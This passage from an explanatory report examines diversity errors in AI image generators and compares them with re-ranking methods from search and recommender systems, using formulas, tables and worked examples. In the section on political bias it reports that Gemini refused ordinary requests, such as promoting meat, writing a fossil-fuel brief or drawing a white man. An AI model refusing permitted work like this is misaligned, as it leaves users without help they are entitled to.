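A diversity measure can also fail to apply when it should. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 and read its revised prompts. For "a group of rich people", the revised prompt could include the word "diverse", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. For "rich people" alone, the revised prompt didn't mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it.

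The results were worse for the request "a successful person": all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man in Western business dress. The revised prompts described the suit and the office tower but left out ethnicity, gender and age, so the image model filled those in from its defaults. The rewriter was meant to add these details, but in these tests, whether it did seemed to depend on a small change in wording.

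Meta, whose image tool put Asian women in colonial America, also had a tool that struggled to show people of different races together when users asked for it. Thorbecke, in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, reported that it apparently failed to draw couples or friends of different races.

In December 2025, the Guardian's *Google’s AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised ‘white saviour’ visuals* described tens of attempts at the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" with a later Google model. All but two of the images showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Black children are a reasonable default for most of the continent, but the prompt doesn't specify the volunteer's race or sex. The people pictured in Balestrio's 2026 audit were also mostly white. Neither finding proves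 that Google overcorrected after 2024, because the models and prompts were different.

### Political bias or an error of scope?

Critics on the right saw the pictures as a product of Google's politics. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first thought Google was timid and feared bad press about bias. Thompson then blamed Google's culture, after users found that Gemini refused to help promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels, and gave no definite answer when asked whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. Thompson argued that a timid company would not express such opinions so openly. Thompson also quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" and that Google should have foreseen a request as ordinary as one for Vikings.

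Hot Air's *Former Google Insiders* (2024), an opinion blog's account of interviews in The Free Press, goes further and calls the result intentional. Its main source, Shaun Maguire, was an investment partner at Google Ventures for three years. That experience gives him a basis for judging the company's culture, but not first-hand knowledge of how engineers built the image feature.

Albergotti argues that Gemini's errors had an engineering cause. Adobe's Firefly made the same errors, although Adobe trained it on stock, openly licensed and public-domain images and has no history of employee activism like Google's. In Albergotti's account, developers were correcting for training data with too many white people, and their models applied the correction even where it was wrong. Albergotti also calls this weakness inherent in the architecture of generative AI. The ImageFX test is evidence against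 that last claim, since Imagen 2 apparently drew medieval England correctly when Gemini wasn't involved.

There is little evidence that Google deliberately falsified history. Google says it chose to vary people by default, which was a judgement about values as well as a commercial decision for a product with users around the world. The missing exemption explains the pictures of the soldiers and the founders without any further motive. Gemini's written answers are better evidence of a political lean in the chatbot, though they reveal little about how the image feature worked. Brin accepted that the chatbot "leans left in many cases" but called this unintentional.

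The refusals are harder to explain as a simple error of scope, because forgetting to exempt historical subjects would not make Gemini refuse a request for a picture of a white man. If it refused such requests more often than equivalent ones for other races, as users reported, then either someone judged unevenly which subjects were sensitive or the training introduced a bias. No one has published a count that compares the refusals by race. The failures at Adobe and Meta rule out an explanation that depends on Google alone, but all three companies may have shared an outlook and tested mainly for the stereotypes that worried them. Gemini's instructions and Google's pre-launch test results would help show which explanation is right, but Raghavan's explanation included neither.

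## How do recommender systems balance relevance and variety?

The problem of how much variety to show arose in search engines and recommender systems long before it arose in image generators. If a viewer likes romances, a film service can fill the screen with them. Each film is a sensible suggestion, but the viewer may want something else that evening. Researchers have been writing formulas for this problem since the 1990s, some of which are also relevant to generated images.

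A recommender starts with a model that scores every item by how likely a particular user is to want it. The simplest list is the ten items with the highest scores, but because the model scores each item separately, all ten could be near-duplicates. Re-ranking adds a second step that chooses the final ten from a longer list of candidates, often 50 or 100, taking the whole list into account. This is easy to add to an existing system because the first model doesn't change.

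There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten items from 50, so a re-ranking program can't try them all. Instead it selects greedily, picking one item, then the item that adds most to the first, and so on. The resulting list may not be the best possible, but if the score has diminishing returns, so that an item adds less to a longer list than to a shorter one, greedy selection achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible score.

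### Penalising similarity

The earliest of these methods that is still in wide use is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for search results. It scores each candidate document d as

MMR(d) = (1 − λ) · Sim₁(d, q) − λ · max Sim₂(d, d′)

q is the query, and d′ stands for each document already on the list. Sim₁ measures how well a document matches the query, and Sim₂ measures how similar two documents are. The diversity weight λ runs from 0 (only relevance counts) to 1 (only variety counts). Carbonell and Goldstein attached λ to relevance instead, so their scale is reversed.

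Suppose document A matches the query at 0.9, B at 0.85 and C at 0.6. B is nearly a copy of A (similarity 0.95), while C has little in common with A (0.1). A ranks first because it is the most relevant. The remaining scores weight relevance by 1 − λ and subtract similarity to A weighted by λ. With λ at 0.5, B scores 0.425 − 0.475 = −0.05 and C scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so C ranks second. With λ at 0.1, B scores 0.67 and C scores 0.53, so B ranks second.

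Carbonell and Goldstein tested MMR on five undergraduates, four of whom chose it over a standard ranking for a search task. Three of the five found that MMR was better for exploring a subject and the standard ranking for looking closely at one part of it. The researchers suggest starting a search with λ at about 0.7 and lowering it to about 0.3 once the user knows what to look for. Five students are too few to establish much, but later researchers also found that the right amount of variety depends on the task.

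MMR has no list of what the variety should cover. It rewards any difference, so a document can score well for being unlike the others in a way the user doesn't care about.

Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, applied a similar idea to books and tested it on readers. Their method, topic diversification, compares books by their place in Amazon's subject catalogue, which had 13,525 topics. At each step it ranks the remaining books twice, by predicted appeal and by how little they resemble the books already on the list. It then adds the book with the lowest combined rank:

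combined rank(b) = (1 − λ) · appeal rank(b) + λ · dissimilarity rank(b)

With λ at 0.4, a book ranked 3rd for appeal and 20th for dissimilarity scores 9.8. A book ranked 10th for appeal and 2nd for dissimilarity scores 6.8, so it goes on the list first because lower scores are better.

The team used two standard recommenders. A user-based recommender finds people whose ratings are similar to the reader's and suggests books they liked, while an item-based one suggests books with ratings similar to those of books the reader already likes. In tests on past ratings, diversification made both less accurate, and accuracy fell most steeply as λ rose from 0.2 to 0.4.

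They then gave each of 2,125 members of BookCrossing, a book-swapping site, a list of ten books, with λ set between 0 and 0.9. Average ratings of the individual books fell as λ rose. But satisfaction with the item-based lists as a whole peaked at a λ of about 0.4, where on average no more than three of the ten books had changed. At 0.9, readers were less satisfied than with no diversification. Diversification had no measurable effect on satisfaction with the user-based lists.

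So people can prefer a list whose items they rate lower. The evidence is fairly weak, because the peak was significant only at the 10% level and appeared with only one of the two recommenders. The undiversified item-based lists were also slightly less popular than the user-based ones, which left them more room for improvement.

### Covering the likely meanings of a query

A search engine can estimate what people mean by a query, which is often more useful than knowing how similar two pages are. "Flash", for example, could refer to Adobe's Flash player, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a British village. Methods that use such estimates are called intent-aware.

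Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, set out to maximise the chance that an average user finds at least one useful result. For a set of results S, that chance is

P(S | q) = Σ_c P(c | q) · [ 1 − Π_{d∈S} (1 − V(d | q, c)) ]

P(c | q) is the probability that someone who types q means c, and V(d | q, c) is the probability that page d satisfies that person. The product is the probability that every page fails, so the term in square brackets is the probability that at least one succeeds.

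This formula gives more weight to more likely meanings, but it doesn't allocate results in proportion to their probability. Agrawal and colleagues argue against proportional allocation. If 60% of the people who search for "Flash" mean the software, a proportional rule would give it six of the ten results, even though the first, Adobe's own site, may already satisfy nearly all of those people.

In their worked example, 70% of users have meaning 1 in mind and 30% have meaning 2. The best page for meaning 1 satisfies 50% of the people who want it, the second 20% and the third 15%. Three pages for meaning 2 satisfy 33% each. The algorithm multiplies each page's figure by a running weight for its meaning. The weight starts at the meaning's probability and shrinks as the list serves that meaning better:

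| Place | Weight of meaning 1 | Weight of meaning 2 | Page added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Best for meaning 1 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | First for meaning 2 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Second for meaning 1 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Second for meaning 2 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.13 | Third for meaning 2 | 0.044 |

The gains add up to a 63% chance of satisfying a user, and the less common meaning gets three of the five places. But if no page serves the main meaning well, the algorithm keeps adding pages for it and may leave a rarer meaning out.

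Agrawal and colleagues used an algorithm to re-rank results for about 900 ambiguous queries, and its rankings scored higher than those of three commercial search engines. But the scoring relied on the same estimates of users' meanings that the algorithm had used. In a second test, on 200 queries, paid online workers chose the meanings and judged the pages. The algorithm scored only slightly higher than the one search engine in that test, 0.869 to 0.860 on a measure of ranking quality for the top five results.

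Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010), in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, replaced the fixed catalogue of meanings with sub-queries, such as the suggestions that a search engine offers while someone types. Their method, xQuAD, scores a page as

(1 − λ) · P(d | q) + λ · Σ_i [ P(q_i | q) · P(d | q_i) · Π_{d_j∈S} (1 − P(d_j | q_i)) ]

The first term is the page's relevance to the query. The second multiplies three things for each sub-query q_i: its importance, how well the page covers it, and how much of it the pages already on the list leave uncovered. A near-copy of a listed page scores badly because earlier pages already cover the same sub-queries, so the program never has to compare two pages directly.

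The researchers tested xQuAD on 50 queries for which human assessors had written out the sub-topics. On a measure that combines relevance and diversity, xQuAD raised a standard search method's score from 0.159 to 0.208. MMR lowered the score to 0.120, and the researchers' reconstruction of Agrawal and colleagues' algorithm lowered it to 0.110. When they replaced the assessors' sub-topics with suggestions from three commercial search engines, xQuAD scored 0.129, 0.163 and 0.171. Its performance therefore depended heavily on having the right sub-topics, and with one engine's suggestions it scored below the standard method alone.

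These tests did not adjust λ for each query, although some queries need more variety than others. "Java" could mean a programming language, coffee or an island, while "java development kit download" is much less ambiguous. In selective diversification, which the same three researchers also proposed in 2010, the system sets λ for each query based on the values that worked best for similar past queries. The results for a query with one clear meaning can then keep their original ranking, because the second term disappears when λ is 0.

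### Matching a target mix

Unlike these methods, the approach in *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) aims for a particular mix. Someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get a list that is about 70% romance and 30% action. Steck, a researcher at Netflix, calls this property calibration.

A recommender that aims only for accuracy may not produce such a list. If it knows only this viewer's genre preferences, it will be right 70% of the time by always predicting romance, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) by predicting the two genres at random in a 70:30 ratio. Information about individual films doesn't necessarily help. Using MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, Steck estimated that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. This viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so they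 are more likely to play even the tenth romance than the top action film, and the top ten are all romances.

Steck measures the gap between the target distribution p and the list's own distribution q with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

C(p, q) = Σ_g p(g) · log( p(g) / q̃(g) )

q̃(g) = (1 − α) · q(g) + α · p(g)

The sum runs over all genres g. The second line is a smoothing term. Without it, a list with no action films would involve dividing by zero, and the penalty would be infinite. Steck mixes in 1% of the target (α = 0.01), which keeps the penalty finite but large. For the 70:30 viewer and a list of ten films, the formula gives these penalties:

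| Romance : action | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 5 : 5 | 0.081 |
| 6 : 4 | 0.021 |
| 7 : 3 | 0 |
| 8 : 2 | 0.028 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.149 |
| 10 : 0 | 1.134 |

Replacing the last action film with a romance adds about 36 times as much to the penalty as replacing the first, so the formula discourages dropping a small interest entirely.

The re-ranking step looks for the list I that maximises

(1 − λ) · s(I) − λ · C(p, q(I))

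where s(I) is the sum of the films' predicted scores. It builds the list greedily. Suppose it has picked seven romances and two action films and needs one more. Another action film would bring the penalty to 0, and another romance would bring it to 0.028. With λ at 0.5, the romance wins only if its predicted score is more than 0.028 higher. With λ at 0.99, it would have to be about 2.7 higher.

Steck tested this on about 10 million MovieLens ratings of four stars or more from 140,000 users, treating each rating as a viewing. The measure of accuracy was recall, the share of deliberately hidden viewings that the recommendations recovered:

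| λ | Recall, top 10 | Penalty, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Penalty, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

For lists of ten, a λ of 0.2 cut the penalty by 31% with no visible loss of recall, and a λ of 0.5 cut it by 60% while recall fell by 5%. Recall dropped quickly at higher values, and at 0.99 it had fallen by more than half. Lists of 50 have more room for minor interests, and for these a λ of 0.95 cut the penalty by 80% while recall fell by only 2%. Steck suggests using a small λ at the top of a list and a larger one further down, so that the first few films stay close to the original ranking.

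Calibration differs from diversity in the usual sense. With two genres, romance and action, the most diverse list is half of each, whatever the viewer likes. A calibrated list matches the genre proportions in the viewer's history, so it never introduces a new genre. Steck addresses this by blending the target with a second distribution, such as equal shares for every genre or the average across all users. The same algorithm works with any target, so somebody has to choose one.

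### Calibration and intent-aware methods compared

*A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations* (Kaya and Bridge, 2019) describes a listener who plays jazz 70% of the time and rock 30% of the time. Calibration aims for seven jazz songs and three rock songs in a list of ten. xQuAD's choices also depend on how well each song suits the listener. If the first four jazz songs are very likely to please, a fifth adds little, and the list may end up with more rock than jazz. If the jazz songs are poor matches, xQuAD may keep adding them and include no rock.

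The researchers ran both methods on MovieLens and on the listening histories of about 376,000 people, re-ranking 100 candidates into lists of ten. As expected, calibration by genre came closest to each user's mix of genres, with xQuAD second. On MovieLens, both methods soon reduced precision (the share of recommended items that matched the user's hidden choices) as λ rose, and calibration reduced it faster. Precision fell less on the music data.

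Kaya and Bridge then replaced genres with subprofiles, which are groups of items in a user's own history that appeal to the same people. With subprofiles, precision on MovieLens fell below the original recommender's level only when λ reached 0.7 for calibration and 0.8 for the intent-aware method. On the music data, both methods were more precise than the original recommender at every setting. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore came from using genres as the categories rather than from diversification itself.

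Kaya and Bridge were testing their own subprofile approach, and they used past behaviour, not live users. Precision is still a fair test in one respect, because it doesn't depend on either set of categories. MMR's lists were among the most varied when the researchers compared items in pairs, but they almost always had the worst precision. Steck's blended target added a little variety but reduced precision and calibration.

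### Why accuracy and variety seem to conflict

Recall and precision both depend on how many relevant items a list contains. In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue that measuring accuracy this way creates part of the conflict between relevance and variety, because people use only a few of the items they see.

Suppose a viewer wants an action film with probability 0.7 and a romance with probability 0.3, would enjoy any film of the right kind, and will watch one of two recommended films. Two action films contain 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 relevant films on average, but they satisfy the viewer only 70% of the time. One film of each kind contains 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 relevant films on average and always satisfies the viewer. A measure that counts relevant films scores the two action films higher, even though the second adds nothing, since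 a viewer who wants action needs only one and a viewer who wants romance will enjoy neither.

In Peng and colleagues' general model, the user takes the best k items from a list of n. When k equals n and items of every type vary in value in the same way, the best list contains only the most likely type. When k is small and the list is long, each further item of one type adds less value, so the best list is usually varied. Agrawal and colleagues' goal of at least one useful result is the case where k is 1 and each item either satisfies the user or doesn't.

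The best mix depends on how much items of the same type differ in value to the user. In several versions of the model, the share of type t in a long list approaches

share(t) = p_t^γ / Σ_i p_i^γ

where p_t is the probability that the user wants type t. A γ of 0 gives every type an equal share, 1 gives proportional shares, and higher values favour the most likely type. For the viewer with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the results are:

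| Value of films within the preferred genre | γ | Action | Romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each satisfies or doesn't, with the same chance | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum | 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Exponential: high values are increasingly rare | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, α = 2): a few films are worth far more than the rest | 2 | 84% | 16% |

The exponential case reproduces Steck's calibration. The expected value of the best film in a genre then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of films listed from that genre, so the best list maximises 0.7 · log(a₁) + 0.3 · log(a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of action films and romances. The maximum is at 0.7/a₁ = 0.3/a₂, which gives a 70:30 split. Calibration is therefore the best policy under this assumption about how films vary, but other assumptions call for more or less variety.

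A type's popularity can become irrelevant to its share of a list. Peng and colleagues give the example of grocery stores, which devote more space to ice cream than to milk although more people buy milk. Any one milk product is likely to suit a milk buyer, so a few products satisfy nearly everyone. People are pickier about ice cream, so a store needs more kinds. If q is the probability that a product suits someone who wants that type, each type's share of a long list is proportional to 1 / log(1/(1 − q)). With q at 0.9 for milk and 0.2 for ice cream, ice cream gets about ten times as much space, however many more shoppers want milk.

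Peng and colleagues present this as only a partial explanation. Their model assumes that a user wants one type of item at a time and that each item belongs to one type, and many of the results hold only for long lists. The explanation fits Ziegler and colleagues' survey, in which readers of the item-based lists liked a moderately diversified list better even though they rated its books lower. It also suggests that some of the recall lost in Steck's tests came from dropping films the viewer didn't need, although recall alone can't show how much. For someone who will watch both films, two action films are the better choice in this model, by 1.4 to 1.0. Variety then needs another justification, such as the viewer's enjoyment of a change.

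## Which recommender methods carry over to generated images, and which do not?

A re-ranking program weighs how relevant each item is against the make-up of the whole list. A developer can describe the choice of images in the same terms:

| In a recommender | In image generation |
|---|---|
| Candidate items | Images the model could draw |
| Relevance score | Fit with the request and the facts |
| User's history | Target distribution |
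| Recommended list | Set of images returned |

Recommender methods carry over only partly to generated images. A film service can measure its target mix of genres from a viewer's history, which shows how much romance they watch. A request for a picture comes with no such record, so somebody has to choose the target. Relevance for images also includes both fit to the request and factual accuracy. A picture of Black soldiers in German uniform may fit the words "a German army unit in 1943" and still contradict the historical record.

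### The soldiers as a re-ranking problem

Suppose a user asks for four images of a German army unit in 1943 and, according to the historical record, every soldier in the unit belonged to the same one of four racial groups. Each image shows a single group and scores 1 if it is accurate and 0 otherwise. Steck's objective adds up the scores, weighted by 1 − λ, and subtracts a penalty for departing from the target mix of groups, weighted by λ.

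With an equal-shares target, each group should appear in a quarter of the images. If all four images are accurate, the smoothing (α = 0.01) turns shares of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0% into 99.25% and three of 0.25%. The penalty, using natural logarithms, is

C = 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.9925) + 3 × 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.0025) = −0.345 + 3.454 = 3.109

The table compares this set with others in which each inaccurate image shows a different group:

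| Accurate images | Total score | Penalty, equal shares | Best set under equal shares when λ is | Penalty, recorded make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.109 | below 0.481 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.030 | 0.481 to 0.488 | 0.284 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | 0.488 to 0.505 | 0.683 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | above 0.505 | 1.357 |

Under equal shares, the best set goes from entirely accurate to fully mixed as λ rises from 0.48 to 0.51, which leaves a developer little room for a compromise. The switching point also depends on the scale of the scores. If an accurate image scored 10 instead of 1, the accurate set would remain the best up to a λ of about 0.90, so a setting such as 0.5 means little unless the scale is known.

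If the target is instead the recorded make-up of the unit, the accurate set has the highest score and no penalty, so it wins at every λ below 1. It also wins at λ = 1, where relevance has no weight, because the target already contains the relevant fact. The choice of target therefore matters more than the value of λ. Steck suggests mixing some equal shares into the target to add variety, but this can make an inaccurate set win again. If equal shares make up a fifth of the target, a set with one inaccurate image wins once λ passes about 0.94.

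A rewriter that adds ancestries at random has no relevance term, so it does not check whether the revised prompt still fits the facts. It behaves like a re-ranker with λ set to 1 and a target that ignores the request, except that the developer has no λ to lower.

### Variety that stops when only one answer is plausible

Intent-aware methods avoid this problem if their estimates are right. They weight each possible reading of a request by its probability, as in the version Kaya and Bridge tested. For images, the readings would be the groups that the people shown could plausibly belong to. "A doctor" allows several groups, so an image of someone from a group not yet in the set adds diversity. For the army unit, one group has probability 1, so an image of any other group adds no diversity and is less relevant. The accurate image therefore scores higher at every λ below 1.

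Historical subjects don't need a separate rule, because the outputs stop varying when there is no uncertainty. But the system still needs a source to establish that the probability is 1, and a log of what users usually click on would be a poor one.

Methods that reward coverage of a fixed list of categories don't have this property. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, train an image model by giving it credit for each category that appears somewhere in a set of its images. If the model draws category d with probability q_d, the expected number of categories in k images is

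Σ_d [ 1 − (1 − q_d)^k ]

For four images and four groups, an accurate model of the army unit gets a reward of 1. A model that gives every group an equal chance gets 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) = 2.73, so this training would reward the false pictures. The formula is close to the intent-aware one, and multiplying each category's term by the probability of that reading would remove the reward for the false groups. Onoda and colleagues allow for such weights but kept them equal in their experiments. They acknowledge that an equal target doesn't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group.

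For open requests, their method works fairly well. They generated 16 images for each of 200 occupations with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and scored the racial mix of all the images combined from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal shares. Training raised the score from 0.494 to 0.771, as measured by an independent classifier, with no loss on automatic measures of image quality. But this combined score can hide a strong skew within each occupation, and individual sets improved much less. The share of 16-image sets that included all five racial categories rose from 9% to 19%. It would be 86% if every category were equally likely in each image.

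### No stock of true pictures

A re-ranker chooses among existing items, which in image search gives some protection against falsehood. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2024) cites a finding that women made up 10% of Google's top 100 image results for "CEO" in 2015, when 28% of US chief executives were women. A search engine can correct that by moving photographs of real female chief executives up the page. Diversifying too much makes the results less relevant, but they are still photographs of real people.

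An image model has no collection of candidates to choose from, and will draw a female signer of the Declaration of Independence as readily as a female doctor, even though all the signers were men. Researchers have tried several ways to supply candidates.

The closest equivalent to re-ranking is to generate many images and keep a few. In *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) choose four images by adding scores for how well each one fits the prompt and how much each pair differs. The fit score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how closely a picture matches a text. Finishing 64 candidates in 20 steps each would take 1,280 runs of the image model, so the program judges candidates by rough previews and discards half of them after each early step, which cuts the total to 184 runs. In 23,226 judgements, raters preferred the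 results to those of rival methods for both variety and quality.

Selecting from a large pool of images would help include women in pictures of doctors. If 7% of a generator's pictures of doctors show women, as in the Bloomberg study, four independent images contain no woman about 75% of the time. A pool of 64 contains at least one 99% of the time, so a selection program can usually include one. However, Parmar and colleagues measured general visual variety, not race or sex. Their method also can't select what the model never produces. Every candidate for "a photo of a Ferrari" was red, so the final four were red too.

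For constrained requests, a narrow pool of images can help. If the model generates only historically accurate soldiers, no selection rule can make the set inaccurate. But if inaccurate images get into the pool, CLIP may not remove them, because it scores how well an image matches the prompt, not whether it is historically accurate.

*FairRAG* (Shrestha, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses a pool of real photographs instead. The system searches about 331,000 pictures of people using the request plus the phrase "with any age, gender, skin tone". It then picks a balanced group from the results and instructs the image model to copy those three attributes from each photograph. Across 80 professions, this raised a diversity score covering combinations of the attributes from 0.188 to 0.438. Simply writing the attributes into the prompt gave a score of 0.341.

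These photographs show real people, but an image made from them can still be false. The system takes a woman's apparent age, sex and skin tone from a photograph and applies them to the person in the generated image. This is fine if the prompt asks for a doctor, but it would be wrong if the prompt asked for a signer of the Declaration of Independence, because all the signers were men. Shrestha and colleagues tested only neutral prompts about professions, so their results don't show how often such errors would occur.

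Prompt rewriting diversifies the request instead of selecting from a pool of candidates. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a user chooses a target distribution, and a language model splits the request into versions such as "a doctor with light skin" and "a doctor with dark skin", which the image model then draws. A recommender scores its candidates before it diversifies them, so an irrelevant item starts with a low score. Prompt rewriting sets the attribute before there is any image to score. A later score could still reject an inaccurate image, but if every version of the prompt specifies the wrong people, there may be no accurate image to replace it.

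### When the list has one item

Many image platforms show four to eight pictures at a time, according to Parmar and colleagues, but OpenAI's API returns one by default. Calibration works badly for a single image. If the target is 39% women, the share among US doctors, Steck's formula gives a picture of a man a penalty of 1.50 and a picture of a woman a penalty of 2.44. When both fit the request equally well, the program picks the man every time, so no women appear. Onoda and colleagues' formula also fails to encourage variety in this case, because it equals 1 whatever the mix when k is 1.

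Search researchers faced the same problem with rankings, because only one page can come first. If several pages are equally relevant, a fixed order always favours the same one. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) replaces the fixed order with a random choice among possible orders, so that equally relevant pages can receive equal attention over many searches. An image generator can similarly draw a woman with probability 0.39 each time somebody asks for a doctor.

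Steck considered recommending films by picking a genre at random, weighted by the viewer's tastes, and then picking a film within it. This keeps the genres in proportion but makes recommendations less accurate, because the program sometimes picks films the viewer is unlikely to want. Random choice reduces accuracy much less for "a doctor", because a picture of a woman is as correct as a picture of a man. It therefore suits image generators better than re-ranking does, but the probabilities have to depend on the request, and for the army unit the generator must always choose the same group.

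The purpose of variety can also change with generated images. Peng and colleagues justify varied lists by pointing out that people use only the best few items. This reasoning applies to a designer who asks for four pictures of doctors and puts one in a brochure. But a teacher who puts all four pictures of the army unit on a slide uses each one as a depiction of the past, so one accurate picture doesn't make up for three false ones.

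### Variety within a picture and across pictures

Counting is harder when a picture contains several people. Suppose a user asks for four pictures, each showing four nurses. Each picture could show a different one of four groups, or every picture could show one nurse from each group. Both sets contain 16 nurses in equal shares. Steck's formula lets a film belong partly to several genres, so ten films that are half romance and half action count the same as five romance films and five action films. Applied to the nurses, the formula would give both sets a penalty of 0, though they would look very different to a user.

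In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) measured variety within each picture separately from racial imbalance across all the pictures. They asked two image models for groups of two to four people in 30 occupations, producing 4,500 images for each method and model. The variety score is 0 if everyone in a picture belongs to the same combination of race and sex, and 1 if everyone belongs to a different one. The imbalance score is 0 if racial groups have equal shares, and 1 if a single group fills all the pictures.

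| Method | Variety within pictures, FLUX.1-Dev | Imbalance across pictures, FLUX.1-Dev | Variety within pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Imbalance across pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.549 | 0.615 |
| One shift for the whole picture | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.319 | 0.069 |
| A separate shift for each person | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.832 | 0.306 |

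Embedding Arithmetic, in the middle row, pushes everyone in a picture towards the same group. It nearly balanced the totals, but it made the people within each picture more alike than with no steering. The researchers' own method, in the last row, locates each person partway through the drawing process, assigns each one a race and sex at random, and steers only the part of the picture that contains that person. For pictures of three people, this raised the time per picture from 7.8 to 14.6 seconds.

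The researchers also ran a study with 65 completed sessions. Raters judged the individually steered pictures more diverse than the unsteered ones 88.5% of the time, but they preferred the steered ones overall 47.4% of the time, which is roughly a tie.

DALL·E 3's rewriter also assigned ancestry to each person separately, which is how it produced an implausible family at a picnic. The new method doesn't check the request either. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön warn that it would redistribute the people in "four male doctors" and suggest adding a component that checks the prompt first. The right amount of variety within a picture depends on the group shown. The staff of a large hospital may vary widely, relatives usually share some ancestry, and the signers of the Declaration were all white men.

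### A measure that moved from search to image generation

Counting one attribute at a time can miss gaps. If half of a set are white women and the other half are Black men, the set is balanced by race and by sex but contains no Black women. Oesterling and colleagues designed multi-group proportional representation (MPR) to detect such gaps in image search. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, adapted it to generators:

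MPR(C, G_q, R) = max over c in C of | average of c over G_q − average of c over R |

G_q is the distribution of images a model produces for request q, and R is a reference population. C is a collection of tests, each of which turns an image into a number, such as +1 for a Black woman and −1 for anyone else. MPR is the largest gap, across all tests in C, between a test's average over G_q and its average over R. In the example above, this test averages −1 over the images. If a quarter of the reference population are Black women, it averages −0.5 there, so the gap is 0.5.

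A larger collection of tests finds more gaps but needs more images to measure them reliably. Jung and colleagues cite a case with 27 attributes and over 7 billion combinations, too many to check individually, so they use linear functions or short decision trees as tests.

The reference can change with the request, in which case Jung and colleagues write it as R_q. Their example is "an image of a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete". Only men played in that tournament, so a measure should not penalise a model for leaving out women. They also mention Gemini's images of 1943 soldiers. The worked example changes the reference in the same way, by replacing equal shares with the recorded make-up.

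They tested the idea on "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC", an early computer programmed by six women. One reference had equal numbers of men and women, and the other came from the top 100 Google image results for the prompt. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without the guidance method FairDiffusion. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Against equal shares | Against Google's image results |
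|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| With FairDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.32 |

FairDiffusion came close to equal shares of women and men, but its share of women was still well below the historical reference. More women would have made these pictures more accurate, so a method that aims for parity stops too early in this case.

The historical reference was inaccurate. Jung and colleagues describe it as women-only but also say the search results showed mostly women. With two groups, their formula gives twice the difference between the share of women in the generated images and the share in the reference, so the scores imply a reference of about 65% women. Against a women-only reference, FairDiffusion would have scored about 1 instead of 0.32. Image search was a convenient source for R_q, but using it understated FairDiffusion's error by about two-thirds.

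FairDiffusion and two similar methods, all built to balance gender alone, were also tested with MPR on pictures of chief executives. All three did much worse once the tests included age and race, and one did worse than the unmodified model when race was included.

MPR carried over easily to generated images, but lowering it required a different method. Oesterling and colleagues' search algorithm picks relevant items from a database while keeping MPR below a limit. Jung and colleagues had no database to pick from, so they fine-tuned the image model instead. Averaged over occupations such as chef and nurse, MPR fell from 1.18 to 0.08 for gender and from 1.89 to 0.25 for gender, age and race together. The best results from existing methods were 0.13 and 0.44. Fit with the prompt, measured by CLIP score, fell only from 0.31 to 0.30.

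Those occupations are open requests, and the default reference in the experiments was a set of faces balanced by gender, age and race. Jung and colleagues used the request-dependent reference to measure models and do not report training a model on it. Training on it would require a reliable R_q for each kind of constrained request, and the ENIAC test shows that a plausible source can easily give a wrong R_q.

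## Must greater diversity cost accuracy?

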